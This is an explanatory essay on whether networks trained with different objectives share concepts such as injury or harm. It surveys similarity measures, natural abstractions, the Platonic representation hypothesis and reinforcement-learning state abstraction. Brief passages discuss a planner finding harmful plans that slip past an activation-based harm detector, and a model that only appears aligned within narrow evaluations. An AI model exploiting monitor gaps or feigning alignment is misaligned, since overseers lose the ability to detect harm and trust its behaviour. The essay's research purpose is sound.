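# Do Learned Representations Depend on the Training Objective Enough to Threaten Shared Concepts?

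## The question and how representations are compared

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn inputs, such as photographs or text, into outputs, such as labels, words or actions. Along the way, it computes intermediate descriptions of the input, called representations. The network learns these during training, when an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to improve its score on a chosen measure, called the training objective. Two networks trained on the same inputs with different objectives may therefore learn different representations of those inputs.

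Two hypothetical networks process the same hospital's photographs, which include broken wrists, burns and bruises. One has learned to rank patients by how urgently they need treatment, the other to predict how much an insurer will pay. A concept here means a distinction that a system draws among inputs and can use again on new ones. Will both networks have a concept of injury? If so, will the two concepts cover the same cases, including a bruise that heals untreated and costs the insurer nothing?

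The same question arises for harm, consent, honesty and fairness, the value-relevant concepts people need to state what they want from an AI system. An instruction to avoid harm is of limited use to a system whose closest concept is expense. Some researchers expect the problem to be small. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that increasingly capable networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality. The related idea of natural abstractions is that many kinds of capable learners would come to use the same summaries of the world. Other researchers expect the training objective to determine which concepts form, or attribute any convergence to shared data and similar training. To test any of these positions, researchers need a way to compare the internal representations of two networks.

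### Layers and training objectives

A neural network is a chain of layers, each a function that computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's output. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write this chain as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$ in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. The representation of an input at layer $l$ is the vector that layer $l$ outputs for it. For $n$ inputs, these vectors form a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron in the layer. A comparison of two models usually starts from two such matrices, with the same inputs in the same order.

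Researchers have to choose which layer to compare, and conventions differ. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), a comparison of 64 vision models, typically uses the next-to-last layer of classifiers, an average-pooling layer of models trained without labels, and the image encoder of models trained on images with text. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by scoring the possible pairs of layers and keeping the highest score.

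Six families of training objective recur in this literature. In *supervised classification*, people label each input, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. This rewards the model for keeping information that distinguishes the labels. If the labels are dog breeds, an injured spaniel and a healthy one get the same label, so the objective doesn't reward the model for telling them apart.

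*Contrastive learning* needs no labels. Software makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recoloring it, and training pulls the representations of the two copies together while pushing those of other pictures away. This rewards the model for keeping what identifies the picture and discarding what the alterations change. In *masked reconstruction*, the model receives a picture with patches missing and fills in the pixels. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as the average squared error over the missing patches. Texture and lighting affect that average a good deal, and a small wound affects it roughly in proportion to the pixels it fills.

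Training objectives that involve text favor different information. *Next-token prediction*, the initial training of most language models, raises the probability a model assigns to the word or word fragment that comes next. It rewards the model for keeping anything that helps predict what people write, including their errors and euphemisms, but not for keeping facts that leave no trace in text. *Image-text matching*, the method behind the CLIP family of models, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its own caption receive similar vectors and mismatched pairs receive dissimilar ones. This rewards the model for keeping what captions mention.

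In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The distinctions worth keeping are those that change which action earns the most reward. If a delivery robot is rewarded for each parcel it delivers, telling an injured pedestrian from a resting one doesn't increase its reward unless the difference affects the delivery. For chatbots, the reward often comes indirectly from people. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate model is trained on human ratings and then scores new outputs.

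The discussion so far covers only the distinctions that the training objective rewards. A network may well retain others, because an unrewarded distinction can persist as a by-product of rewarded ones, and because the training data and architecture also affect what the network retains. How much more it retains is an empirical question.

### Measures of agreement

Comparing two representations number by number is not meaningful, because the twelfth neuron of one network has no particular counterpart in another, and the two layers may differ in width. Most measures instead compare how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another.

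Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose, compares all pairwise similarities at once. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two matrices of activity, after subtracting each neuron's average from its column. Let $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$, so that $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first model and $L_{ij}$ the same for the second. In its common linear form,

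$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities, read as long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tables are identical apart from overall scale. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging a representation leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it in only one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose a score that is sensitive to stretching because they proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear change, including stretches, cannot distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs (barring degenerate cases). Modern layers are wide enough for this to happen in practice.

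Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came to machine learning from neuroscience, where an early use was to compare the visual cortex of monkeys with that of humans. To compare two models, researchers compute the distance between each model's representations of every pair of inputs. For $n$ inputs, this gives a list of $n(n-1)/2$ distances per model, and the researchers then correlate the two lists. The result depends on which distance and correlation measures they choose. Takahashi and colleagues illustrate a weakness of RSA with a constructed case in which a model that separates animals from vehicles but blurs the species can correlate with human judgments about as well as a model that also gets the species right.

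Mutual $k$-nearest-neighbor agreement (mutual kNN) looks only at each input's immediate surroundings. For input $i$, let $S_A(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbors in model A and $S_B(i)$ the corresponding set in model B. The score is the average overlap:

$$m_{\mathrm{NN}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

The neighbor score ignores the order of neighbors within a set and everything outside it. If the neighbor sets were random, the expected score would be $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for the 10 neighbors and 1,000 images that Huh and colleagues used to compare vision models. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend of agreement between models. They argued that CKA is stricter than the question requires, since it may not matter exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in each model's representation. This is a reasonable argument for measuring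 local structure, but models with a high neighbor score may still differ in how they arrange the images overall.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter freezes two trained networks, joins the early layers of one to the late layers of the other, and trains a single layer in between to translate. This layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) reports the result as a *stitching penalty*, which is the error of the combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

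A stitching penalty has meaningful units. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that swapping in another network's layers lowers accuracy by that much, whereas it is hard to say what separates a CKA of 0.9 from one of 0.8. Stitching also disregards useless activity. Adding a thousand columns of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, even though no information has been lost, while a stitching layer can simply drop the extra columns. However, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends on the task used to measure the error.

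Unlike the other four methods, a probe starts from a property that a person has named. The experimenter labels a set of inputs, for example by whether each shows an injury, and trains a simple classifier or regression to predict the label from the representation. A linear probe computes $w^{\mathsf T}h + b$, where $h$ is the representation and $w$ and $b$ are fitted parameters, and the sign of the result gives the yes-or-no prediction. If the probe does well on inputs it was not fitted to, a simple model can recover the property from the representation.

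### An example with six inputs

Suppose that two models each represent a photograph by a single number. The models and the numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut hand | 0 | 0 |
| Burned arm | 1 | 1 |
| Cracked cup | 3 | 10 |
| Dented car | 4 | 11 |
| Family picnic | 10 | 3 |
| Birthday party | 11 | 4 |

Model A puts everything damaged toward one end, whether person or object, while Model B does the same with everything that has people in it, whether hurt or not. In both models, the cut hand's nearest neighbor is the burned arm, the cup's is the car, and the picnic's is the party, so mutual kNN with $k = 1$ gives a perfect score of 1.

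The distances, however, differ between the models. The cut hand lies 3 units from the cracked cup in model A and 10 units from it in model B, while the picnic lies 10 units from the cup in model A and 3 in model B. Over all 15 pairs, the two models' distances correlate at about −0.10, which is the RSA score, and linear CKA is less than 0.01. Even the neighbor score drops to 0.5 at $k = 2$, where the expected score for random neighbor sets is 0.4. So a report that these two models "agree" or "disagree" means little unless it names the measure and, for mutual kNN, the value of $k$.

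A probe for injury succeeds on both models, since the rule "below 2" picks out the hand and the arm in either column. Whether stitching succeeds depends on what the late layers of model B detect. If they detect injuries by that same rule, the early layers of model A can feed them without any loss. If they detect damaged objects by the rule "above 7", stitching fails, because in model A the cup and the car sit between the injuries and the parties, and shifting or rescaling a single number cannot move them to one end. The best available translation still gets two of the six photographs wrong.

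### Five senses in which a concept can be shared

Whether any of these results shows that the two models share a concept of injury depends on what "share a concept" means. The phrase can refer to at least five conditions, and two systems can meet some without meeting the others.

The weakest test is *readout*, which a model passes if a probe can recover the concept from its representation. Both invented models pass. Because the person who trains the probe supplies the labels, passing shows that the information is accessible, but not whether the model itself groups the cases that way for any purpose.

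*Organization* is the condition that CKA, RSA and mutual kNN address. Two models share a concept in this sense if they place it similarly among other concepts, for example with injury closer to damage than to festivity. Klabunde and colleagues note that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs, so an apparent match in organization does not guarantee a match in behavior. They also note that similar outputs can come from different representations, which Muttenthaler and colleagues compare to two sorting algorithms that return the same sorted list by different steps. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to inferring content from a similarity score at all, and calls for an analysis based on tasks.

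A third condition, *coverage*, is that the two concepts pick out the same cases even among unusual inputs. Suppose a seventh photograph shows a man whose prosthetic leg has cracked. Model A might place it at 1.7 and model B at 6, so the rule that worked on the six earlier photographs would classify it as an injury in one model but not the other. Agreement on a standard test set gives limited assurance of coverage because the set may contain only easy cases, and inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify differences in model behavior, according to Klabunde and colleagues. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes a similar point about structure. Two representations can arrange one collection of inputs identically and diverge on another, so any claim of convergence is relative to the inputs used to support it.

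*Robustness* means that coverage survives when something optimizes against the concept. Inputs that a search process has selected because the concept fails on them are a harder test than unusual inputs that turn up by chance. A detector that misses one injury in ten thousand looks excellent on a random sample. But at that rate, a planner that searches through a million harmful plans would find about a hundred that the detector passes. Ordinary comparisons can miss differences in robustness. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes incompatibilities between robust networks (those trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs) and non-robust ones that standard stitching had missed.

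The last condition is *use*, meaning that the concept guides what the system does. A swindler may understand honesty in detail and apply that understanding to deceiving people. In a network, a probe may read injury from one layer even though later layers make no use of that information. Evidence of use comes from intervention, which means changing the representation along some direction and observing whether the output changes accordingly. Yao and colleagues warn that the direction in which a probe reads a concept and the direction in which an experimenter should push to change it are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Converting one into the other, they add, requires an extra assumption about the geometry of the space.

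Stitching does not fit wholly into any one of the five. It shows that one network's late layers can use another network's representation on a given task. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that even clustered random noise can pass that test.

Alignment research tries to build AI systems that act in accordance with human values, and its plans depend on different conditions. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity and alerts a person to likely harm needs readout, plus coverage of the situations the model will meet. A plan to locate the model's own concept of harm and train the model to minimize it also needs robustness, because training is a search and will find gaps in that concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that most work on value alignment adjusts and checks outputs, and that checking outputs is not enough to predict whether a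 model will stay aligned or only appears aligned within a narrow evaluation. Closing that gap would require evidence about use, gathered on inputs that the evaluation did not include.

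## The case that the world fixes the concepts

Some researchers expect the triage network and the insurer's network to end up with the same concept of injury if both become capable enough. On this view, injuries are a regularity in the world. They change how people move, what they can do next week and what their doctors write down, so a learner that predicts such things well has to track injuries. The training objective affects how soon a learner forms the concept, but has little effect on which concept it forms.

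The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines a claim about the physical world with one about learners. According to the explainer *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?*, the information that matters far away from most systems has far fewer dimensions than the systems themselves. For example, a driver crossing a steel bridge needs to know its weight limit, but not the position of every atom. The claim about learners is that a wide variety of them will come to use roughly the same summaries of these systems, which are also the concepts people use.

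### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two mathematical conditions for such a summary. A latent is a variable that a model infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. In a container of gas at a steady temperature $\Lambda$, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two separate chunks, each much larger than a molecule.

*Mediation* requires that for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, the state of one chunk carries no further information about the other:

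$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

The chaotic motion of the molecules makes this approximately true. *Redundancy* requires that either chunk alone determine the latent, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. This also holds approximately, because a careful measurement of either chunk gives nearly the same temperature. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

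A variable can be redundant without mediating. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The majority result is nearly redundant, since it is usually the same in both batches. But it doesn't mediate, because a coin that lands mostly heads might do so 51% of the time or 99%, and the first batch would help Carol predict the second even if she already knew the majority result. The coin's bias does mediate, because the flips are independent given the bias. Each batch also gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent.

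### When one model's concepts translate into another's

Two learners, Alice and Bob, can make identical predictions while using quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if her latent is natural.

Bob's latent mediates between the two chunks of gas, so everything they have in common passes through it. Each chunk alone reveals the temperature, so they have the temperature in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, suppose that Bob uses the complete state of the first chunk as his latent, which mediates trivially. For Alice's latent to be a function of his even then, the first chunk alone must determine it. The same reasoning applies to the second chunk, so her latent must be redundant.

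The result also holds approximately. In the coin example, each batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's majority result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, compared with the full bit Carol had before any flips.

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observations, agree on how to divide those observations into parts, and each have latents that fully explain how the parts are related. The training objective can interfere with the first condition. A network that predicts insurance payments need not predict how one part of a photograph relates to another, and the theorem doesn't apply to a network that makes no such predictions.

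Even where the theorem applies, it is only about information and doesn't limit how hard the translation is to compute. If Bob tracks every molecule, his latent determines the temperature, but he may never have computed it, and a linear probe might not find it. So the theorem alone does not establish even readout, the weakest of the five senses in which two systems can share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for why learners would represent natural latents explicitly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, which favors it in systems that cannot rely on any single input.

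Critics have asked how much of the world has this structure. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's earlier work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the definitions depended on the choice of variables, that the theorems concerned infinite limits, and that no major experiment had tested the project almost two years after Wentworth announced it. Wentworth agreed about the infinite limits, and the explicit error bounds in the 2025 theorem partly answer that objection. On the choice of variables, he replied that physics provides a preferred division, because nearby things interact and distant things mostly don't. The reviewers were not convinced, because a physicist may reasonably describe a cloud of particles by its center of mass and each particle's distance from it. That description mixes variables from everywhere in the cloud.

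A further difficulty is that everyday concepts do not always have a natural latent. No single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. In the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay on the same theory, a defender conceded that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. He suggested asking instead whether most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms would be enough to recognize the dog, but added that the obvious way to formalize this fails. The essay presents natural latents as a foundation for richer structures that its authors have yet to build. Consent looks harder still, because a signature or a nod indicates consent only in combination with facts about pressure, age and understanding, which may lie far from the scene and leave no trace in it.

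### Learners with unusual goals

The theorem leaves open whether a learner will form a concept that doesn't appear in its goal. One critic of the hypothesis illustrates the problem with a small game in which two programs turn pixels black or white on a 36-pixel grid. One program earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for a white rim and a black central square. Both programs have to be short, so neither can store a separate instruction for each pixel. The critic expects the first to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to form "rim" and "middle", although both see the same grid in the same way.

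Wentworth replies that an environment contains a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a fully general agent needs nearly all of them. A narrower or weaker agent will use only some, and agents with similar senses and goals will tend to use similar subsets. But he doesn't expect a continuum of slightly different concepts, even among weak agents.

Wentworth argues that in practice nearly all highly capable systems should use natural abstractions. He accepts that a system could in principle do without them, for instance by simulating its surroundings at the quantum level, but that would take exponentially more computation, exponentially more training data, or both. He extends this even to an agent whose only goal is to put particular atoms in particular places and keep them there. Such an agent has to predict weather, machines and people, and it can't feasibly do that atom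 by atom.

A delivery robot that earns a reward for each parcel has no use for a concept of injury if it runs on a fixed track in a warehouse. If it has to cross a city, it needs to predict which pedestrians will step aside and where ambulances will block the road, and to work out why a street is closed. A concept of injury helps with all three, even though the reward still depends only on parcels delivered.

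The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. If each round starts with every pixel set independently at random, no part of the starting grid carries information about any other part, and the grid has no natural latent except a trivial constant. The hypothesis then predicts no shared concepts, so the reward can determine which concepts are learned without contradicting it. The hypothesis therefore matters only to the extent that the real world has more structure than the grid, which it plainly does.

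The cost argument supports the claim that a capable system will have *some* concept of injury better than it supports any particular boundary for that concept. A system with no such concept would be at a serious disadvantage, but whether the concept includes a bruise that heals untreated probably makes almost no difference. The step from rough overlap to full coverage depends on Wentworth's further claim that the natural abstractions are discrete, which neither the theorem nor the cost argument proves for concepts of this kind.

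### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue from the behavior of actual networks that representations converge. On their account, photographs, sentences and other data are records of events in the world, and a model trained on any of these records can infer the statistics of the events. As models improve, their representations should therefore converge, even if they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* distinguishes a modest reading, on which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. The evidence so far bears mainly on the modest reading, which would be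 enough for many purposes in alignment research.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. One is the *multitask scaling hypothesis*, which holds that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A network that only ranks patients by urgency can treat a painful but minor sprain and a mild cold alike. If it must also predict how long each patient will be off work and which specialist will see them, it needs to distinguish the two. Each added task or data point rules out some representations, so models that do more should have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues add that several common objectives already amount to many tasks. Filling in a randomly masked picture is a different problem for each mask, and predicting the next word requires grammar in one sentence and chemistry in another. They expect such objectives to constrain a model more than classification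 with a single set of labels does.

The *capacity hypothesis* is that larger models are more likely to converge than smaller ones. If a best representation for an objective exists, a small network may be unable to express it and learn one of many approximations instead, whereas large networks of different designs can all reach it. The *simplicity bias hypothesis* is that deep networks tend toward simple solutions, and larger ones more strongly. This would explain why a network with billions of parameters doesn't represent dogs in a needlessly complicated way of its own.

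Of these causes, only the pressure of many tasks could make models with different objectives alike. Capacity makes two models more alike only if the same representation is best for both of their objectives, a condition that Huh and colleagues state. Simplicity has a similar limit, because the simplest way to sort photographs by dog breed need not include anything about injuries. This part of the case therefore depends on whether the pressure of many tasks is strong enough in practice.

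### What an idealized learner recovers

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for a simplified world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each kind of record, such as pictures or words, captures every event without loss, so each event has exactly one picture and one description. The learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random.

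For this task, the best possible score for a pair depends on how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. If the learner computes its score as the inner product of two representations, training pushes it toward

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $P(x_a \mid x_b)$ is the probability of finding $x_a$ near $x_b$ in time, $P(x_a)$ is its overall probability, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. Suppose that ambulances appear in 1% of all moments but in 20% of moments near a siren. The value for the pair is then $\log 20$, or about 3. If ambulances are no more common near picnics than elsewhere, the value for ambulance and picnic is $\log 1 = 0$.

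Because each event has exactly one picture and one description, the picture of an ambulance occurs near the picture of a siren exactly as often as the word "ambulance" occurs near the word "siren". A learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on words therefore learn the same table of similarities, apart from the constant. This holds exactly only if the frequencies with which events occur together also vary smoothly enough, a condition the appendix calls "somewhat strict".

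In a test on real data, Huh and colleagues compared how colors are arranged in photographs, language models and human perception. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that lay within four pixels of each other in photographs and computed how often different colors occurred together. They also took the representations of 20 color words from two language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive color. This is striking for models trained only on text, although 20 words is a small sample and color is an unusually simple domain.

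The derivation is little evidence about what happens when the objective changes, because both learners in it have the same objective and differ only in their data. Even a small change to the contrastive task, such as which observations count as a pair, changes the frequencies that the learner recovers. The derivation also requires every record to be lossless, which is far from reality. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that where two kinds of data carry different information, models can agree only up to a limit set by the information the data share. That limit seems likely to apply to the concepts of honesty and consent, which photographs rarely show.

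### Agreement between vision and language models

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing models trained on images with models trained on text. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models with several training objectives, including classification, masked reconstruction and image-text matching. They gave the pictures' captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). They then compared the models by mutual kNN with $k = 10$, treating each picture and its caption as the same input.

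Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More capable vision models also agreed more with language models. The highest score was 0.16, so on average 1.6 of the 10 neighbors matched, compared with about 0.1 of 10 for random neighbor sets. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain. Longer captions describe more of the picture, and using them raised the score, as the idea of an information limit predicts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) has since reanalyzed the experiment.

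The results also show an effect of the objective. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. After further training to classify pictures, the CLIP models agreed with language models less. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it predicts divergence on narrow tasks, and that classification is one. This reply is consistent, but it means that training on a narrow task can undo the convergence produced by earlier training on a broad one.

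A companion experiment compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more. This fits the multitask hypothesis, but it isn't a strong test of whether the objective matters, because 60 of the 78 models had some form of contrastive training. Those 60 differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic.

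### Translation between text embeddings

If two models arrange the same meanings in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their representations without any matched examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this on text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, with no passages in common, and has to find the correspondence from the shapes of the two collections alone.

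The translator maps vectors from either model into a common space, and from there into either model's space. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network classifies as real. A translated vector could look realistic and still be wrong, so training adds three requirements. A vector mapped into the common space and back to its own model's space must come out nearly unchanged, a vector translated into the other model's space and back must return close to where it started, and the translator must preserve the similarities between vectors.

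Jha and colleagues tested the translator on new passages, in batches of 8,192. Across all 20 pairings of five text models, the translated vector was closest to the correct target in 82% to 100% of cases. Some pairings were easy because models built on the same underlying network were often compatible without translation. But translation also succeeded between models built on different networks, where untranslated vectors did no better than chance. On medical records, which differ greatly from the encyclopedia-based training text, the results ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) applies linear transformations to the same problem.

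This is much stronger evidence of shared organization than a neighbor score of 0.16, because the translator could not have succeeded unless the two collections had closely matching shapes. However, Jha and colleagues state their conjecture only for networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. They came closest to varying the objective in one test, with CLIP's text vectors, and translation became much less reliable. Translation into CLIP's space found the correct target in 0% to 35% of cases, and translation out of it in 0% to 72%. CLIP also differs from the other models in its training data and vector length, so the drop can't be attributed to the objective alone.

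### What the view predicts about changing the objective

Both hypotheses allow that the training objective sometimes matters. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. They accept that a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and that a specialized system may do best with shortcuts "detached from reality". Wentworth similarly expects narrow agents to use different subsets of the natural abstractions.

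This view predicts that if two models receive the same information, the differences due to their objectives should shrink as both models grow and take on more tasks. Broad objectives such as next-token prediction should also produce more similar representations than narrow classification does. Wentworth's version adds that a model without a given concept should lack it entirely, rather than have a version with a slightly shifted boundary. In the hospital example, an insurer's small network might represent only expense. A much more capable network that also has to forecast recoveries, lawsuits and repeat visits should have a concept of injury that includes a bruise that costs nothing to treat.

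The critic who proposed the pixel game objects that the hypothesis becomes trivial if its defenders can excuse every failure by citing differences in senses, environments, computing limits or goals. The objection is fair about goals, because if agreement requires similar goals, it offers little reassurance about systems trained for different ones. The hypothesis is worth testing only if it predicts that capable, general systems will agree even when their objectives differ substantially. It would count against the hypothesis if such systems had the same information and still persistently disagreed about where a concept's boundary lies.

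Even if these predictions hold, they concern what a system represents, not what it tries to achieve. An agent that cares only about its atoms would have a concept of injury but no reason to prevent any. Systems that converge on a statistical model of the world also converge on the world as the data record it. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their training data more accurately and exaggerate them less. A model could therefore learn exactly how people apply the word "fair", including when they apply it unfairly.

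## The case that the objective fixes the concepts

The opposing view is that the triage network and the insurer's network will form different concepts from the same photographs because their training rewards different distinctions. Its proponents accept that many systems end up with similar concepts, but attribute this to the systems rather than the world.

The critic who proposed the pixel game argues that two systems come to share concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, and no amount of teaching would give a tarantula the concept "Bulgaria". Defenders of natural abstractions can accept these cases, since a learner can't form a concept without the relevant information and the capacity to process it. The disagreement is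 about goals, which the pixel game isolates.

### The pixel game

In the game, each system moves a cursor over the six-by-six grid and flips pixels. System A earns a point for each pixel that matches a pattern with a black top half and a white bottom half. System B earns a point for each pixel that matches a pattern with a white outer rim (20 pixels) and a black middle square (16 pixels). Since the systems are otherwise identical, any difference between their concepts must come from their goals.

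The two pairs of concepts are statistically independent. The middle square takes up 8 of the 18 pixels in each half, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is in the middle. A grid that earns A a perfect score earns B 18 points out of 36, the average for a random pattern. A always has the cursor's position, and therefore all the information that B's concepts require, but it doesn't organize or use that information as B does.

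One defender replies that the result changes if both systems play on the same grid. System A then has to predict what B will do, and with enough learning capacity it should acquire "outer rim" and "middle square" as well. This matters outside the game because most AI systems share their surroundings with people, who act on human concepts. But the reply holds only if B's moves affect A's score, A sees enough of them to find the pattern, and predicting them helps A score higher. If A could repaint each pixel as soon as B changed it, A would gain little from knowing B's plan.

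Even then, A might not learn exactly the same concept as B. Their goals conflict on 18 pixels, 10 on the upper rim and 8 in the lower part of the middle square, so the most useful concept for A is "pixels that B will undo". Combined with "top half", this concept is enough to locate the rim, but its boundary depends on A's goal. Similarly, an insurer's network trained to predict what doctors do might learn "conditions that doctors will bill for", which overlaps heavily with injury but excludes untreated bruises.

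Some concepts wouldn't exist without a purpose. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn in chess. Nothing about a piece of wood makes it a pawn, and nobody would invent the concept before having the game. Consent and fairness may be partly like this, since they depend on rules that people have made for living together. A system that has to predict chess players needs the concept of a pawn, but one that only sorts pieces of wood by weight doesn't.

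### What a reward allows an agent to ignore

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this argument. Researchers describe an environment by its states, its actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A *state abstraction* is a function $\phi$ that assigns each state to a group, so that an agent using it can't tell the states in a group apart. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies these functions by what they preserve. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates its definitions, including the following three.

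- An abstraction that preserves the *full dynamics* merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of states with the same probability.
- An abstraction that preserves the *action values* merges states $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.
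- An abstraction that preserves only the *best action* merges two states if the same action is best in both.

Two other kinds fall in between. One preserves the action values under every policy (a rule for choosing actions), and the other preserves the best action and its value. Li and colleagues proved that the five kinds can be ordered from strictest to loosest, so that any abstraction that meets one definition also meets all the looser ones.

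Suppose the delivery robot finds someone lying on the pavement, who is either injured or resting. It can drive on or stop and call for help, and the episode ends after either action. A delivery is worth 10 points, and stopping subtracts 2 points for the delay. The table shows the action values under three invented rewards.

| Reward | Action | Injured | Resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries only | Drive on | 10 | 10 |
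| | Stop | 8 | 8 |
| Deliveries, minus 1 for leaving an injured person | Drive on | 9 | 10 |
| | Stop | 8 | 8 |
| Deliveries, minus 100 for leaving an injured person | Drive on | −90 | 10 |
| | Stop | 8 | 8 |

If only deliveries count, even the strictest kind of abstraction allows the robot to merge the two states. With a fine of 1 point for driving past an injured person, driving on is still best in both states, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action may merge them, but one that preserves the action values must keep them separate. With a penalty of 100, the best actions differ, so every kind of abstraction must keep the states separate. If the robot merges them anyway and 1% of the people it meets are injured, driving on earns 9 points on average and stopping earns 8, so the robot drives past everyone. A robot that distinguishes the states averages 9.98 points by stopping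 only for injured people.

An agent that plans ahead may need distinctions that don't affect its best immediate action, so preserving only the best action can cause trouble. Under the 1-point fine, suppose the robot must choose between a street with an injured person and a street with a resting one, and the first street is quicker by half a point. The true total is 9.5 for the first street and 10 for the second. A robot that has merged the two states values both encounters equally, so it picks the first street and loses half a point. Li and colleagues proved that planning with merged states still finds the best policy for the other four kinds of abstraction, but not always for this one.

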